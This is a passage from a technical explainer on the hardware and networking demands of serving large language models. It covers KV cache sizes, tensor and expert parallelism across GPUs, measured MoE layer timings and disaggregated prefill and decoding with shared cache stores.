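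A million-token conversation then occupies about 28 GB on every GPU. On eight B300s, the weights take up 195 of the 259 GB usable on each GPU, which leaves room for only two conversations of that length. Sixteen B300s would have room for five, because each GPU would hold half as much of the weights. Storing the cache at 8 bits would roughly double the number of conversations that fit. vLLM is developing a way to split the cache among the GPUs and reports 40% higher throughput on some workloads, but the GPUs then have to communicate more at each step.

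### The delay budget in decoding

Speed is another reason to use more chips. During decoding, each chip reads its share of the weights for every new token, so splitting the weights across more chips shortens the read. For one user, eight B200s take 12.7 milliseconds per token to read Llama's 810 GB of weights at 8 TB/s per chip, and sixteen take 6.3 milliseconds.

Tensor parallelism makes this possible, but it requires 252 merges per token in Llama. Xu and colleagues calculate that if communication may take a tenth of each token's 10 to 25 milliseconds, each merge has only 4 to 10 µs, so the method of merging matters. The usual method for large messages passes pieces around a ring, which minimises traffic but takes 14 successive rounds with eight chips. At close to 1 µs per round, it would exceed that limit. For small messages, each chip can send its whole partial result to the other seven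 at once. Each chip then sends about 230 kilobytes instead of 57, but in only one round, and sending the data over NVLink takes about 0.25 µs.

The same arithmetic limits how slow the network between servers can be. Going from eight B200s to sixteen cuts the time spent reading Llama's weights by 6.3 milliseconds per token, or 25 µs for each of the 252 merges. Splitting every layer across two servers therefore helps a single user only if the outer network adds less than 25 µs per merge. Meta avoided this with a pipeline, in which one token's data crosses between the servers once instead of 252 times. The pipeline makes room for the weights but doesn't speed up reading them, because each server has to wait for the other before it can work on the same user's next token.

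Extra chips save less weight-reading time in mixture-of-experts models, at least with one user, because each token needs only some of the weights. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, which take up at most 208 GB even if all of them are stored at 16 bits. Doubling from eight Blackwell GPUs to sixteen saves at most 1.6 milliseconds of reading per token, or under 9 µs per merge if there are two merges in each layer. In a 72-GPU rack, with NVLink connecting all the chips, vLLM measured 111 tokens per second for a single user on eight chips and 118 on sixteen, a gain of only 6%.

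At those speeds, each token takes about 9 milliseconds. Reading the weights takes at most about 3 of those, so most of the time goes to other work, including the merges. The vLLM team rearranged the merges and a multiplication at the end of each MoE layer, which shortened that step by about 20% and sped up generation by 7 to 8%. This implies that the step had been taking about a third of the total time.

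Software can also allow more time for each merge. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass, so one round of merges can produce several tokens. For Kimi K3, each pass yields about 4.7 accepted tokens in coding and 2.6 in creative writing. Speed rose to 331 tokens per second on eight chips and 370 on sixteen. If each pass yields three tokens, Llama's limit of 4 to 10 µs per merge becomes 12 to 30 µs, less the time that drafting takes.

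In prefill, the limit is bandwidth. For an 8,192-token prompt, Llama needs 235 to 470 GB/s per chip to complete each merge in 1 to 2 milliseconds. The 252 merges then add 0.25 to 0.5 seconds before the first token appears. The arithmetic for the same prompt takes about 0.7 seconds on eight B200s at half their peak speed, so communication adds a noticeable delay but takes less time than the arithmetic. A pipeline stage needs 134 to 268 GB/s to pass on the same tokens in 1 to 2 milliseconds, but it does so only once per boundary. The user also waits for prefill only once per request, while any delay in decoding recurs with every token.

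### More users, more replicas

These requirements apply only within a single replica. When one replica is full, the operator starts another, and a router sends new requests to whichever has room. vLLM's deployment guide *Kimi K3* describes adding decoding servers this way and calls them "router-balanced replicas, not a cross-node TP group" (TP is tensor parallelism). Each new server registers with the router automatically and produces tokens without waiting for the others.

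The 16,384 H100s that Meta used to train Llama as 128 synchronised copies could instead serve it as 1,024 independent replicas of sixteen GPUs each. If a GPU failed while serving, the operator would lose about 0.1% of capacity and the requests in progress on that replica. The same failure during training could stop the entire job.

Replicas may still share some data. Several can use a common store of cached prompts, and prefill servers may pass caches to decoding servers. These transfers happen per request or per conversation, so a slow one delays one user without affecting other replicas.

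Separate replicas use more memory than a single group because each stores its own copy of the weights. Fifty Llama conversations of 131,072 tokens need about 3.4 terabytes of cache. One group with a single copy of the weights could hold them on 59 H100s, by the memory bound at 90%. Separate sixteen-GPU replicas, with five conversations each, would take 160 H100s. This is an incentive to build larger groups, but it doesn't by itself require a larger fast domain, because a pipeline across ordinary servers also avoids duplicating the weights. The incentive is weaker for models with small caches, and small models may not fill a server. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* recommends four GPUs per replica for a model with 284 billion parameters, so an eight-GPU server can hold two replicas.

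An operator needs more replicas to serve more users, but the number of chips each replica has to link depends on the model, the context length and the target speed.

### Why reasoning models add pressure

Reasoning models produce far more text per request, which makes slow decoding harder to tolerate. vLLM advises allowing DeepSeek-V4-Pro up to 384K output tokens at its higher effort settings. At the speed measured for Kimi K3 on eight chips, an answer of that length would take 59 minutes, or 20 with speculative decoding. Most answers are much shorter, but the user often sees nothing useful until the reasoning ends, so a speed that was comfortable for reading along may be too slow.

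The total cache also grows faster than answer length, because each longer answer takes up more memory and stays there longer. Suppose a service receives ten requests per second with prompts of 1,000 tokens, and each user gets 50 tokens per second. If answers are 500 tokens long, each request lasts 10 seconds, so 100 are in progress at any time. They average 1,250 cached tokens each, or 125,000 in total. If answers are 20,000 tokens long, each request lasts 400 seconds, so 4,000 are in progress. They average 11,000 cached tokens each, or 44 million in total. Making answers 40 times as long therefore increases the total cache about 350 times.

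With 44 million tokens to store, the total cache would grow from 65 GB to almost 23 TB at Llama's 516 KB per token. At about 5 KB per token, roughly the rate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro at long contexts, it would take up only 220 GB. *DeepSeek-V4* names long reasoning as one of the main reasons for redesigning attention, since the resources needed to process long texts had limited how much reasoning a model could do.

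Conversations with several turns can add to the load. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, thinking is always on, and applications have to send earlier reasoning back with each new turn. That reasoning therefore stays in the context and takes up space in the cache.

Faster decoding reduces the memory needed. If each user received 100 tokens per second instead of 50, requests would finish in half the time and the example would need half as much cache. Additional replicas can also supply the memory without fast links to one another, but they can't make a single long answer arrive sooner. That takes quicker merges, more tokens per pass, or more chips working on the same token. Adding chips helps only while the links between them are fast enough.

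## Spreading a mixture-of-experts model across many chips

Eight B300s can hold Kimi K3, but Moonshot AI recommends using 64 or more chips. DeepSeek has decoded its V3 model on groups of 144 GPUs, though the model fits on one server with eight H200s. In both cases, the aim is to spread the experts so thinly that each chip holds only a few. This requires a dispatch and a combine across the whole group in every MoE layer, and these exchanges are the main reason to think that serving now needs the same kind of network as training.

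### One token's path through a layer

Suppose 64 GPUs are decoding with DeepSeek-V3. Of the model's 61 layers, 58 are MoE layers with 256 experts each, so each GPU holds four experts from each MoE layer, or 232 in total. NVIDIA's *Scaling Large MoE Models with Wide Expert Parallelism on NVL72* gives the same figure.

In this kind of deployment, each GPU usually has its own copy of the attention weights and runs attention only for its own users. When attention finishes, the GPU holds a list of 7,168 numbers for each token. The MoE layer then has four stages:

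1. **Routing.** A small calculation on the token's own GPU scores all 256 experts and picks eight.
2. **Dispatch.** The GPU sends a copy of the list to every GPU that holds one of those eight experts. All the other GPUs do the same with their own tokens.
3. **Expert computation.** Each GPU sorts the tokens it has received by expert and runs each expert on all of its tokens together.
4. **Combine.** The GPUs scale the results by the router's scores and return them to the token's own GPU, which adds them up.

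The next layer's attention can't start until the sum is ready. Two exchanges take place in each of 58 layers, so one forward pass involves 116 exchanges. At one token per pass, a user who receives 50 tokens per second depends on 5,800 exchanges per second.

The merges in tensor parallelism have the same size and destinations every time, but here the router's choices determine how much each GPU sends to each of the others. Communication software therefore often first sends each receiver a count of the tokens it will get. Li and colleagues avoid this step with a method called NVLinkOneSided, in which GPUs joined by NVLink write directly into one another's memory. Each GPU reserves a separate region for every possible sender, so two senders never write to the same place. A token goes to each destination GPU only once, even if several of the experts chosen for that token are on the same GPU.

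The receiving GPU also has to detect when the data has arrived. For small batches, NVLinkOneSided fills the empty slots with a bit pattern that real data never contains, so a token has arrived once the pattern is gone. With this method, one token per GPU makes the round trip in 17.4 µs on eight GPUs, compared with 27.6 µs for a more conventional completion signal and 47.9 µs for DeepEP, DeepSeek's open-source library for the same exchanges.

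### Why a few experts per chip is better than many

Each expert in DeepSeek-V3 consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048, or 44 million parameters, which take up 44 MB at 8 bits each. The table shows the benefits when every GPU is decoding 128 tokens at once, the router spreads the tokens evenly, and each GPU reads its memory at 8 TB/s, as a B200 does.

| | 8 GPUs | 64 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Experts per GPU in each layer | 32 | 4 |
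| Tokens per expert | 32 | 256 |
| Expert weights each GPU reads per layer | 1.4 GB | 0.18 GB |
| Time to read them | 176 µs | 22 µs |
| Expert weights each GPU stores, all layers | 82 GB | 10 GB |

Each GPU does the same amount of arithmetic in both cases, because 128 tokens with eight experts each make 1,024 token-expert pairs per GPU. But on 64 GPUs, each one reads an eighth as many weights, which cuts the reading time over 58 layers from 10.2 milliseconds to 1.3. The larger group also frees about 71 GB on each GPU. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the model's KV cache as 70 KB per token, so the freed memory can hold about a million more tokens of conversation.

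Larger batches per expert also make better use of the arithmetic units. According to *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks*, a B200 using 16-bit numbers needs about 281 operations per byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units busy, which here requires about 281 tokens per expert. Each token uses only 1 in 32 experts, so the whole group needs about 9,000 tokens at a time, however many chips it has.

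With eight GPUs, that means 1,125 users on each. At 8,192 tokens per conversation, their caches would take up about 650 GB per GPU, more than three times a B200's memory. With 64 GPUs, each would serve 141 users and need 81 GB for their caches, which fits. An operator who wants to use the chips fully therefore has a reason to spread the experts across many GPUs even when the model fits in one server.

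### The bandwidth the exchanges need

Xu and colleagues estimate the bandwidth from a case in which each chip processes 512 tokens. Every token goes to eight experts as 7,168 numbers of two bytes each, so dispatch sends

$$512 \times 8 \times 7{,}168 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 58.7 \text{ MB}$$

per chip, and combine returns about the same amount. If the two exchanges together may delay the layer by 0.5 to 1 millisecond, each chip needs 117 to 235 GB/s. That is too much for Blackwell's scale-out network, at 50 to 100 GB/s, but well within NVLink's 900 GB/s.

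Some of the assumptions make the estimate too high. DeepSeek dispatches 8-bit numbers and uses 16 bits only for the results, which reduces the traffic to 88 MB and the requirement to 88 to 176 GB/s. Another assumption is that the chips do no other work during the exchange, but much MoE serving software is designed to let them.

However, this time limit suits prefill better and is too long for decoding. At 0.5 to 1 millisecond for each of 58 layers, a pass would take at least 29 to 58 milliseconds, so no user could receive more than 34 tokens per second without speculative decoding. A more realistic case for decoding might be 128 tokens per chip and a limit of 100 microseconds per layer, or 5.8 milliseconds per pass. With 8-bit dispatch, each chip then sends 22 MB per layer, which requires 220 GB/s. The batch is smaller but the time limit is shorter, so the required bandwidth is still within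 the range that Xu and colleagues found.

Newer models don't necessarily send more data per token. Kimi K3 compresses each token from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before sending it to the experts, but it also uses 16 experts per token instead of eight (Zarka, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026, *Breaking Routing and Inter-Device Dependencies in Mixture-of-Experts*). Based on the message sizes that Li and colleagues list, a token generates up to 176 KB of traffic per layer in Kimi K3, 172 KB in DeepSeek-V3 and 93 KB in the smaller DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

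### Measurements from 8 to 64 GPUs

In November 2026, Li and colleagues measured the effect of width directly by running single MoE layers on one GB200 rack. They spread the experts over 8, 16, 32 or 64 GPUs and kept the number of tokens per GPU fixed. One of their two test models was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. According to SGLang's *DeepSeek V4 1*, it has 40 layers with 384 experts each, and each layer uses six of its experts for each token. The model is heavily used, because DeepSeek has also sent it all requests for the older V4-Pro since September 2026.

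The table gives the time for one layer in microseconds. MegaMoE, DeepSeek's alternative to NVLinkOneSided, combines the exchanges and the expert computation in a single program so that some tokens can travel while the GPU works on others.

| Tokens per GPU | NVLinkOneSided, 8 GPUs | NVLinkOneSided, 64 GPUs | MegaMoE, 8 GPUs | MegaMoE, 64 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 37 | 46 | 50 |
| 16 | 66 | 49 | 83 | 56 |
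| 128 | 182 | 103 | 179 | 87 |
| 256 | 208 | 173 | 188 | 113 |
| 1,024 | 438 | 487 | 294 | 251 |
| 4,096 | 1,379 | 1,759 | 902 | 790 |

Spreading the experts across more GPUs helps most at intermediate batch sizes. With 128 tokens per GPU, every expert receives tokens, so a GPU in a group of eight reads the weights of all 48 of its experts, while a GPU in a group of 64 reads the weights of only six.

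With one token per GPU, each GPU receives about six token-expert pairs and reads about six experts whatever the group size, so it gains nothing from the larger group. At 1,024 tokens and above, arithmetic takes most of the time, and the amount per GPU doesn't change with group size. NVLinkOneSided is slower in the larger group at these token counts because its exchanges take longer and don't overlap with computation. MegaMoE still gains 12 to 15% from the larger group.

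Real decoding batches appear to fall in the range where spreading the model across more chips helps. Li and colleagues cite a DeepSeek benchmark in which each GPU serves 64 users at about 250 tokens per second per user. Speculative decoding adds three draft tokens per user, so each pass processes 256 tokens per GPU. At that batch size, MegaMoE saves 75 microseconds per layer on 64 GPUs, or about 3 milliseconds per pass if all 40 layers have experts. That saving is substantial, because a pass takes about 12 milliseconds at 250 tokens per second per user if it yields three accepted tokens.

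Kimi K3, the other test model, has 896 experts per layer and gained more. With MegaMoE and 128 tokens per GPU, its layer time fell from 345 to 143 µs. But its exchanges alone, timed with NVLinkOneSided, slowed from 32 to 64 µs, because each token goes to 16 experts, which can be spread over at most eight GPUs in the small group but up to 16 in the larger ones. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the exchange time rose only from 32 to 37 µs.

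NVIDIA reports a similar gain for a whole serving system. With DeepSeek-R1 in a GB200 rack, EP32 produced up to 1.8 times as many tokens per GPU as EP8 when each user received 100 tokens per second. It adds that models with fewer experts gain less, because the extra communication can take more time than the chips save by reading fewer weights. All these tests used the fast links inside one NVLink domain, so they don't show how much of the gain from a wide group would remain on a slower network.

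### One large group or several smaller ones

*Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* simulates DeepSeek-R1 decoding on 256 B200s, more GPUs than a rack holds. It compares one system with a single copy of the experts to eight independent systems of 32 GPUs each. The smaller systems always have 900 GB/s of bandwidth per GPU, while the large one has 900, 300 or 100 GB/s because fast links among 256 GPUs are harder to build. All weights, caches and messages use 16-bit numbers. The researchers checked their simulator against a real eight-GPU server and DeepEP's published timings.

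The result depends on the length of the text. At 2,048 tokens, the two arrangements had equal throughput at the batch size that fully used the chips, even with 900 GB/s of bandwidth throughout. Each GPU in the large system handles only one expert per layer, but that expert receives eight times as many tokens. Larger batches per expert don't raise throughput here because the smaller systems already have enough tokens per expert to keep their arithmetic units busy.

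At 16,384 tokens, the large system did better, even with its bandwidth reduced to 300 GB/s. Long conversations need a lot of cache, and the eight smaller systems use about 9 TB more memory for duplicate experts, enough to cache about 8,000 conversations of this length. According to *Rethinking*, its conclusions should also hold at lower precision, but with 4-bit experts the memory advantage would shrink to about 2.3 TB.

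Real routers also don't spread tokens evenly. If one expert is popular, its GPU has more work than the others, which have to wait for it. A GPU with many experts usually has a mix of popular and unpopular ones, so its load stays closer to average than that of a GPU with only one or two. At the strongest skew in the simulation, the large system's load was 6.13 times as unbalanced as that of the 32-GPU systems, and the 32-GPU systems performed better. Li and colleagues assumed perfectly even routing in their tests of width, so the gains in the table above are probably close to a best case. When they tested skewed routing on eight GPUs with 1,024 tokens on each, the busiest GPU had up to 1.9 times an even share of the work.

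Operators can reduce this problem by duplicating some experts, as DeepSeek does. NVIDIA's software moves popular experts next to unpopular ones, either according to past traffic or while the system is running, and transfers their weights between forward passes. A wide group is also more fragile than separate replicas, because all the other GPUs have to wait if one fails during an exchange.

### DeepSeek's groups on ordinary servers

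DeepSeek was already running large-scale expert parallelism (EP) on ordinary servers in early 2025, although NVIDIA says that without its rack's bandwidth, communication "would make large-scale EP impractical". Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) summarises the layout that DeepSeek published for V3 and R1. Prefill spread each layer's experts across 32 GPUs in four servers, and decoding spread them across 144 GPUs in 18 servers. DeepSeek added 32 duplicates to the 256 experts in each layer, so each GPU held nine experts per layer for prefill and two for decoding, plus the shared expert that every token uses.

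These were ordinary eight-GPU H800 servers, with only 50 GB/s of bandwidth per GPU between servers. Zhao and colleagues report that the exchanges during serving went entirely through the network cards rather than NVLink, even inside a server. The network cards can move data without taking up the GPU's processing units.

Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* repeats DeepSeek's throughput figures of 73,700 input tokens per second for each prefill server, including cached tokens, and 14,800 output tokens per second for each decoding server, or 1,850 per GPU. Others have since had similar results. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a deployment on twelve servers with eight H100s each, which generated 22,300 tokens per second per server, or about 2,800 per GPU. vLLM reports 2,200 tokens per second per H200 with wide expert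 parallelism.

DeepEP, the software that made this possible on a slow network, has one set of routines for training and prefill and another for decoding. The first set exchanges token counts and then forwards tokens over both networks, as in the V3 training run. The second skips that exchange and sends each token straight to its destinations, which keeps the delay short.

DeepSeek's rule limiting each token to four servers helps only the first set. When decoding puts two experts on each GPU across 18 servers, nearly every copy of a token has to travel separately. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimate nine transfers per token for decoding, one for each of the eight chosen experts and one for the shared expert.

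Overlapping computation with communication probably matters more. DeepSeek divides the users on each GPU into two batches. While the GPU computes for one batch, the network carries the other batch's tokens, and then the batches swap. Prefill uses this simple alternation. For decoding, DeepSeek splits attention into two steps and runs a five-stage pipeline so that computing and sending take closer to the same time.

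In a rough calculation with 8-bit dispatch, 16-bit combine and nine transfers, each token generates 194 KB of traffic per layer, or about 11 MB over all 58 layers. Zhao and colleagues put the usable bandwidth of each network card at 40 GB/s, enough for about 3,600 tokens per second per GPU. DeepSeek's rate of 1,850 was roughly half of that, and the LMSYS rate would be more than three quarters of it on the same cards. The network was fast enough, but GPUs generating tokens twice as fast as DeepSeek's would have used all or nearly all of its capacity.

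### Whether a wide group needs a rack

These deployments show that wide expert parallelism can work without a rack-scale domain. The main drawback of running it on a slower network seems to be lower speed for each user.

Zhao and colleagues calculate an upper limit on that speed. They assume that each GPU holds one expert, that each of the two batches has 32 tokens per GPU, and that computing takes no longer than sending. At 50 GB/s, dispatch and combine then take a total of 121 µs per batch in each layer. The two batches need 242 µs per layer and 14.8 ms for all 61 layers, so a user can receive at most 67 tokens per second. At the 900 GB/s of a GB200 rack, the exchanges take 6.7 µs and the limit rises to about 1,200 tokens per second.

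The second figure is unrealistic because it leaves out fixed delays. On 64 GPUs with 16 tokens each, Li and colleagues measured 19 µs for dispatch and combine. At 20 µs, the limit would be about 410 tokens per second, still six times as high as on the slower network. Operators on the slower network could also shorten each transfer by serving fewer users at a time, since half as many tokens take half as long to send. But each expert would then have fewer tokens to work on, which defeats the purpose of spreading the experts across chips, and fixed delays would make up more of the total time.

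Better overlap reduces the need for bandwidth but doesn't eliminate it. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the combined program behind MegaMoE's approach and calculates that each GB/s of bandwidth can hide the communication for 6.1 trillion operations per second. The ratio is constant because every token that arrives at an expert requires the same amount of arithmetic. At 50 GB/s, a GPU can perform 305 trillion operations per second before the exchange slows it down, which is about a third of an H100's 16-bit peak. At 100 GB/s, the limit is 610 trillion, or 27% of a B200's 16-bit peak. At 900 GB/s, the limit is above both chips' 16-bit peaks. GPUs seldom approach their peak speed when decoding, so a slower network may still be enough, but it leaves little room for improvement.

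Overlapping communication with computation is also hardest in decoding. Zarka and colleagues explain that training can use the backward pass to fill the time, and prefill can split its long prompts into pieces. Decoding produces one token per user in each pass, so there may not be enough work to divide unless many users are active at once. They cite measurements in which communication took nearly half the running time on average in several popular MoE models.

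Their own solution changes the model so that routing can start earlier, which lets both exchanges run during attention. This made decoding up to 1.37 times as fast on one or two servers with four H100s each. It also raised the prediction error by 0.5 to 1% in small models trained from scratch.

Switches could also do part of the work. *INC-MoE* (Stephan, Puscasu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale-out network whose switches copy tokens to all the chips and add up the results on the way back. In a test that imitated four servers, with an ordinary accelerator standing in for the switch, the first token of a response arrived up to 33% sooner than with vLLM's standard method. But this design sends every token to every chip. That wastes few copies when four chips share 64 experts and each token uses eight of them, but it would waste a great many in a group of 144 chips.

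DeepSeek's engineers don't seem to think the slower network is good enough. Zhao and colleagues "strongly recommend" that future hardware combine the links inside and between servers into one system. They also describe how cache transfers and expert traffic can compete for the same connection and cause sudden delays. NVLinkOneSided depends even more on fast links, since it works only if the whole group fits in one NVLink domain. A 72-GPU rack couldn't hold DeepSeek's group of 144, but Blackwell GPUs have more memory than H800s, so an operator may not need such a large group.

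The case for a rack therefore gets stronger as users expect faster answers and as chips generate more tokens. Serving a large MoE model now places much the same demands on the scale-up domain as training one, with tens of chips exchanging tokens at 100 GB/s or more each. But in serving, these exchanges happen only within a replica, and there is no equivalent of the gradient exchange that connects groups of chips in training.

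## Splitting prompt processing from token generation

DeepSeek runs prefill and decoding on separate groups of GPUs, an arrangement called disaggregated serving. Each request changes GPUs partway through, so its KV cache has to cross the network. *ARK* (2026) describes disaggregated serving as common practice and lists four serving programs that support it: vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's Dynamo and llm-d. Disaggregated serving adds traffic that wouldn't exist if one group of chips handled both stages, and that traffic often leaves the scale-up domain.

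### Why operators separate the phases

Prefill and decoding interfere with each other when they share chips. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed take about 20 seconds to process a 100,000-token prompt with Llama 3.1 405B. If they did this in one go, every other user of those chips would wait that long for the next token.

Chunked prefill shortens the wait by cutting the prompt into pieces and processing each one alongside a decoding step for the other users. This also makes fuller use of the arithmetic units. But a piece of 2,000 tokens still takes about 0.4 seconds in this example, a noticeable pause for someone who normally receives a token every 50 milliseconds.

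Separate pools avoid the problem, and each can have the layout that suits its phase. In *Mooncake*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) considered chunked prefill for Moonshot AI's Kimi service but kept the pools separate, partly because very long prompts run faster on several servers in a pipeline, a layout that decoding doesn't need. Separation also saves memory, because a prefill server can send away each layer's cache as soon as it has computed it. Kimi's decoding servers still process a prompt if it is short enough to fit into one step without delaying other users.

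Separation also has drawbacks. Both pools need a full copy of the weights, so the smallest deployment doubles in size. If the mix of prompts and answers changes, one pool may sit idle while requests queue for the other. The transfer can also be slow, even over short distances. *RAPID-Serve* (2026) tested vLLM on one server with eight AMD MI300X GPUs, four for each phase, and found average overheads of 1.4 times for throughput and 1.9 times for the time to the first token. The overheads were usually larger for short prompts, because there was less computation to overlap with the transfer.

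Whether separation is worthwhile depends on the workload, the cost of the network and the size of the system, according to *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of cache management. NVIDIA designed Dynamo to decide for each request whether to use both pools or run the whole request on the decoding GPUs.

### How much data the cache adds

In each of its 61 layers, DeepSeek-V3 stores one compressed vector of 576 numbers per token, at two bytes per number:

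$$61 \times 576 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 70{,}272 \text{ bytes}.$$

Llama 3.1 405B stores 516 KB of cache per token. A token sent as its number in the model's vocabulary takes about 2 bytes, so sending the cache instead of the text multiplies the traffic by about 35,000 for DeepSeek-V3 and 258,000 for Llama. For a 100,000-token prompt, the text is 0.2 MB, while the cache is 7 GB for DeepSeek-V3 and 52 GB for Llama.

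The bandwidth this requires depends on how long prefill takes, because the system can send finished layers while it computes later ones. At 40% of peak speed, eight H200s running DeepSeek-V3 process a prompt of this length at roughly 10,000 tokens per second, and sixteen H100s running Llama process it at roughly 5,000.

When the system reuses cached text, the bandwidth it needs depends on whether the decoding server still holds the earlier cache. Suppose the system processed 95% of the prompt in an earlier turn, so prefill has to compute only 5,000 new tokens. If the decoding server still has the earlier cache, only the new part has to move; otherwise the whole cache has to move in a twentieth of the time that prefill would take without reuse. The table gives the bandwidth needed to finish the transfer by the end of prefill, assuming the processing rates stay the same.

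| 100,000-token prompt | DeepSeek-V3 on 8 GPUs | Llama 3.1 405B on 16 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing cached | 7 GB in 10 s, or 0.7 GB/s | 52 GB in 20 s, or 2.6 GB/s |
| 95% cached, decoder holds it | 0.35 GB in 0.5 s, or 0.7 GB/s | 2.6 GB in 1 s, or 2.6 GB/s |
| 95% cached, decoder lacks it | 7 GB in 0.5 s, or 14 GB/s | 52 GB in 1 s, or 52 GB/s |

In the last row, each GPU sends 1.8 GB/s with DeepSeek-V3 and 3.2 GB/s with Llama, similar to the 1 to 3 GB/s of gradient traffic per GPU in Llama's training run. Without reuse, the rates are only 0.09 and 0.16 GB/s.

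DeepSeek's production figures fall between these cases. Each prefill server handled 73,700 input tokens per second, including cached ones. If the cache for all of those tokens moved to a decoding server, each prefill server sent 5.2 GB/s, or 0.65 GB/s per GPU, which is just over 1% of what the server's network cards can carry.

### From separate pools to shared cache stores

Two designs published in 2024, Splitwise and DistServe, established the basic idea of separate pools. Splitwise was designed to save money and power. DistServe was instead designed to maximise the number of requests per GPU that meet their response-time targets, and its paper reports up to 7.4 times lower cost per query. In both designs, the cache was mainly data to transfer from one pool to the other.

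Mooncake added a shared store so later requests could reuse the cache. The store pools the GPU servers' ordinary memory and solid-state drives, which would otherwise be underused. For each request, a scheduler picks a prefill server and a decoding server. The prefill server fetches any part of the prompt's cache already in the store, computes the rest, and streams each layer's cache to the decoding server's memory as it goes.

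Moonshot AI published an hour of sampled traffic containing 23,608 requests, with prompts averaging 8,590 tokens and answers averaging 182. A store of 1,000 blocks, each covering 512 tokens, would have supplied 34% of the blocks that requests needed, and a store of 50,000 would have supplied 55%. At the 328 KB per token of a model like Llama 2 70B, the larger store would take up about 8.4 terabytes, more than the combined memory of 100 H100s. More than half of the blocks were never reused, but requests read some others tens of thousands of times, so Mooncake keeps extra copies of popular blocks to avoid congestion. In tests that replayed real traffic through a stand-in model, the system handled 75% more requests.

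Dynamo's planning software monitors the prefill queue, the memory in use on the decoding GPUs and the response times, and automatically adds or removes GPUs in either pool to keep the two balanced. NVIDIA reports a sixfold throughput gain for DeepSeek-R1 at intermediate speeds per user, but the figure comes from the company's own simulator.

Other systems have since adopted shared stores. *To Keep or Not to Keep* (2026) lists LMCache, which reuses caches across requests; InfiniStore, which spreads them over networked servers; and several designs that put them in memory shared through CXL, a standard for attaching memory to processors. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek keeps the long-range part of its caches on solid-state drives for at least 72 hours, so a user can return to a conversation days later without the system processing it again.

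### Agents reread long contexts

Coding agents have made cache reuse far more common. An agent runs a command, adds the output to its context and calls the model again, often more than a hundred times in one task. *DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes traces from DeepSeek's reinforcement learning in which the average turn had a context of 32,700 tokens, only 429 of them new. The system could therefore take almost 99% of each prompt from the cache. With so little left to compute, the GPUs were often idle while the cached data loaded.

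The bottleneck was the link to the store. Each server had eight network cards for traffic between GPUs and one for storage, all running at 50 GB/s. Only the prefill servers read from the store, so their storage cards were saturated while those of the decoding servers were almost idle. DualPath lets the decoding servers also read part of the cache and pass it to the prefill servers over the faster GPU network. This raised throughput by a factor of up to 1.87 for batch work and almost doubled it on average for live requests, while still meeting the response-time targets for live requests.

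More efficient attention can make this problem worse. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses sparse attention, which needs less arithmetic because it reads only selected parts of the context, but the system still has to load the whole cache. In the agent traces, V3.2 loads 13 to 36 GB per quadrillion operations, compared with about 5 GB for V3. Hardware changes have added to the problem. Wu and colleagues calculate that the ratio of input and output bandwidth to computing speed fell by a factor of 14.4 between NVIDIA's Ampere and Blackwell generations.

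*An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (Yoon and Yu, 2026) gives the highest estimate of cache traffic between the pools. In its traces from 43 developers, the median turn had 66,700 tokens of context and 1,100 new ones. With Llama 3.1 70B on four H100s, the cache for such a turn is about 22 GB and prefill takes only 176 milliseconds. When the decoding server lacks the earlier cache, the median turn needs 28.6 GB/s per GPU, many times the average gradient traffic per GPU in Llama's training. The rate is high because the model is small enough to process new tokens quickly but has a large cache for its size.

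Each GPU's 400-gigabit network card can supply about 45 GB/s, which is enough. At half that speed, moving 22 GB takes 243 milliseconds, so the user waits an extra 67 milliseconds for the first token. This modest delay recurs at nearly every turn if the system keeps changing decoding servers. An operator can avoid most of these transfers by sending each session back to the same server. With this routing in Yoon and Yu's simulation, the cache was missing on only 7.6% of turns, and the choice of network made almost no difference to response times.

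Many operators nevertheless choose the decoding server by load, since the previous one may be busy by the time a tool finishes. Yoon and Yu report that Mooncake and DeepSeek both do this and send the full cache at every turn. In production data from one application at Alibaba, they found the transfer typically took 1.1 times as long as prefill, so overlapping the two could not hide all of the transfer time. The bandwidth needed therefore depends on scheduling as well as on the model.

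### Smaller caches and prefill in another data centre

Model developers have reduced the traffic more than network engineers have. Cache size depends more on the design of the attention layers than on the number of parameters. For a context of 128,000 tokens, *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives a cache size of 41.9 GB for Llama 3 70B but 8.8 GB for DeepSeek-V2, which has more than three times as many parameters.

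DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash goes much further. Only four of its 40 layers write a cache that covers the whole context, and most of the other layers read from those four caches. Three of the four store one entry for every two tokens and the fourth stores one per token, which makes 2.5 entries per token. At about 4 bits per number, each entry takes 356 bytes, for a total of 890 bytes per token. Every layer also keeps a separate cache for the most recent 128 tokens, which doesn't grow with the context.

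A 100,000-token prompt then needs about 89 MB of long-range cache, compared with 7 GB for DeepSeek-V3. To send the 89 MB in half a second, the whole group of prefill chips would need less than 0.2 GB/s of bandwidth.

Hybrid models also have small caches, because most of their layers keep a fixed-size summary or only a short window of recent text. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, measures how fast eight H200s produce cache data when they process prompts of 32,000 tokens. The rate is 7.5 GB/s for MiniMax-M2.5, which uses full attention in every layer. It is 0.6 GB/s for MiMo-V2-Flash, a larger hybrid model, and 0.3 GB/s for the trillion-parameter hybrid Ring-2.5-1T. A prefill cluster of 512 GPUs would have to send about 480 GB/s with MiniMax-M2.5 but only 21 GB/s with Ring-2.5-1T.

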